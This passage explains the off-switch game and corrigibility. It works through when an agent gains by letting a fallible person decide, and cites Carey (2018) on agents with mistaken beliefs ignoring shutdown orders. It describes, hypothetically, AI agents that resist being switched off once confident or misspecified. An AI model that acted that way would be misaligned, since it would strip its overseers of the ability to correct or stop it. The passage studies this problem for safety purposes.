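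The left side is the value the agent expects if the person decides, and the right side is the most it can expect if it decides by itself. The left side is larger whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. If the agent is certain which it will be, the two sides are equal and it gains nothing by letting the person decide.

People also make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than the 2 expected from going ahead only if *e* is below 40%. An agent that is 95% sure the action is good expects 9 from going ahead and 9.5 − 10*e* from asking, so it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time. As the agent learns more about what people want, which it can do without improving itself, it has less reason to let a fallible person stop it.

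That wouldn't matter much if the agent had learned the right goal, but the main objection to the game is that it assumes this. The agent defers because its goal is to do what people want, and the person's choice is evidence of what that is. An agent that wants paperclips can be completely unsure what people want and still have no reason to let them switch it off.

Carey (2018) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a smaller mistake can have the same effect. If programmers make an error in the agent's starting beliefs or in how it learns about people's values, the agent can become confident of something false and ignore the order to shut down. An off switch is meant for this situation, when the programmers have made a mistake they didn't notice.

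When today's language models comply with shutdown, it is mostly because training has taught them to follow instructions. In Google DeepMind's test, a clear instruction was enough to get compliance. Unlike the agent in the game, a model trained this way doesn't have to be uncertain about anything to comply, but developers can only check that it will in the situations they think to test.
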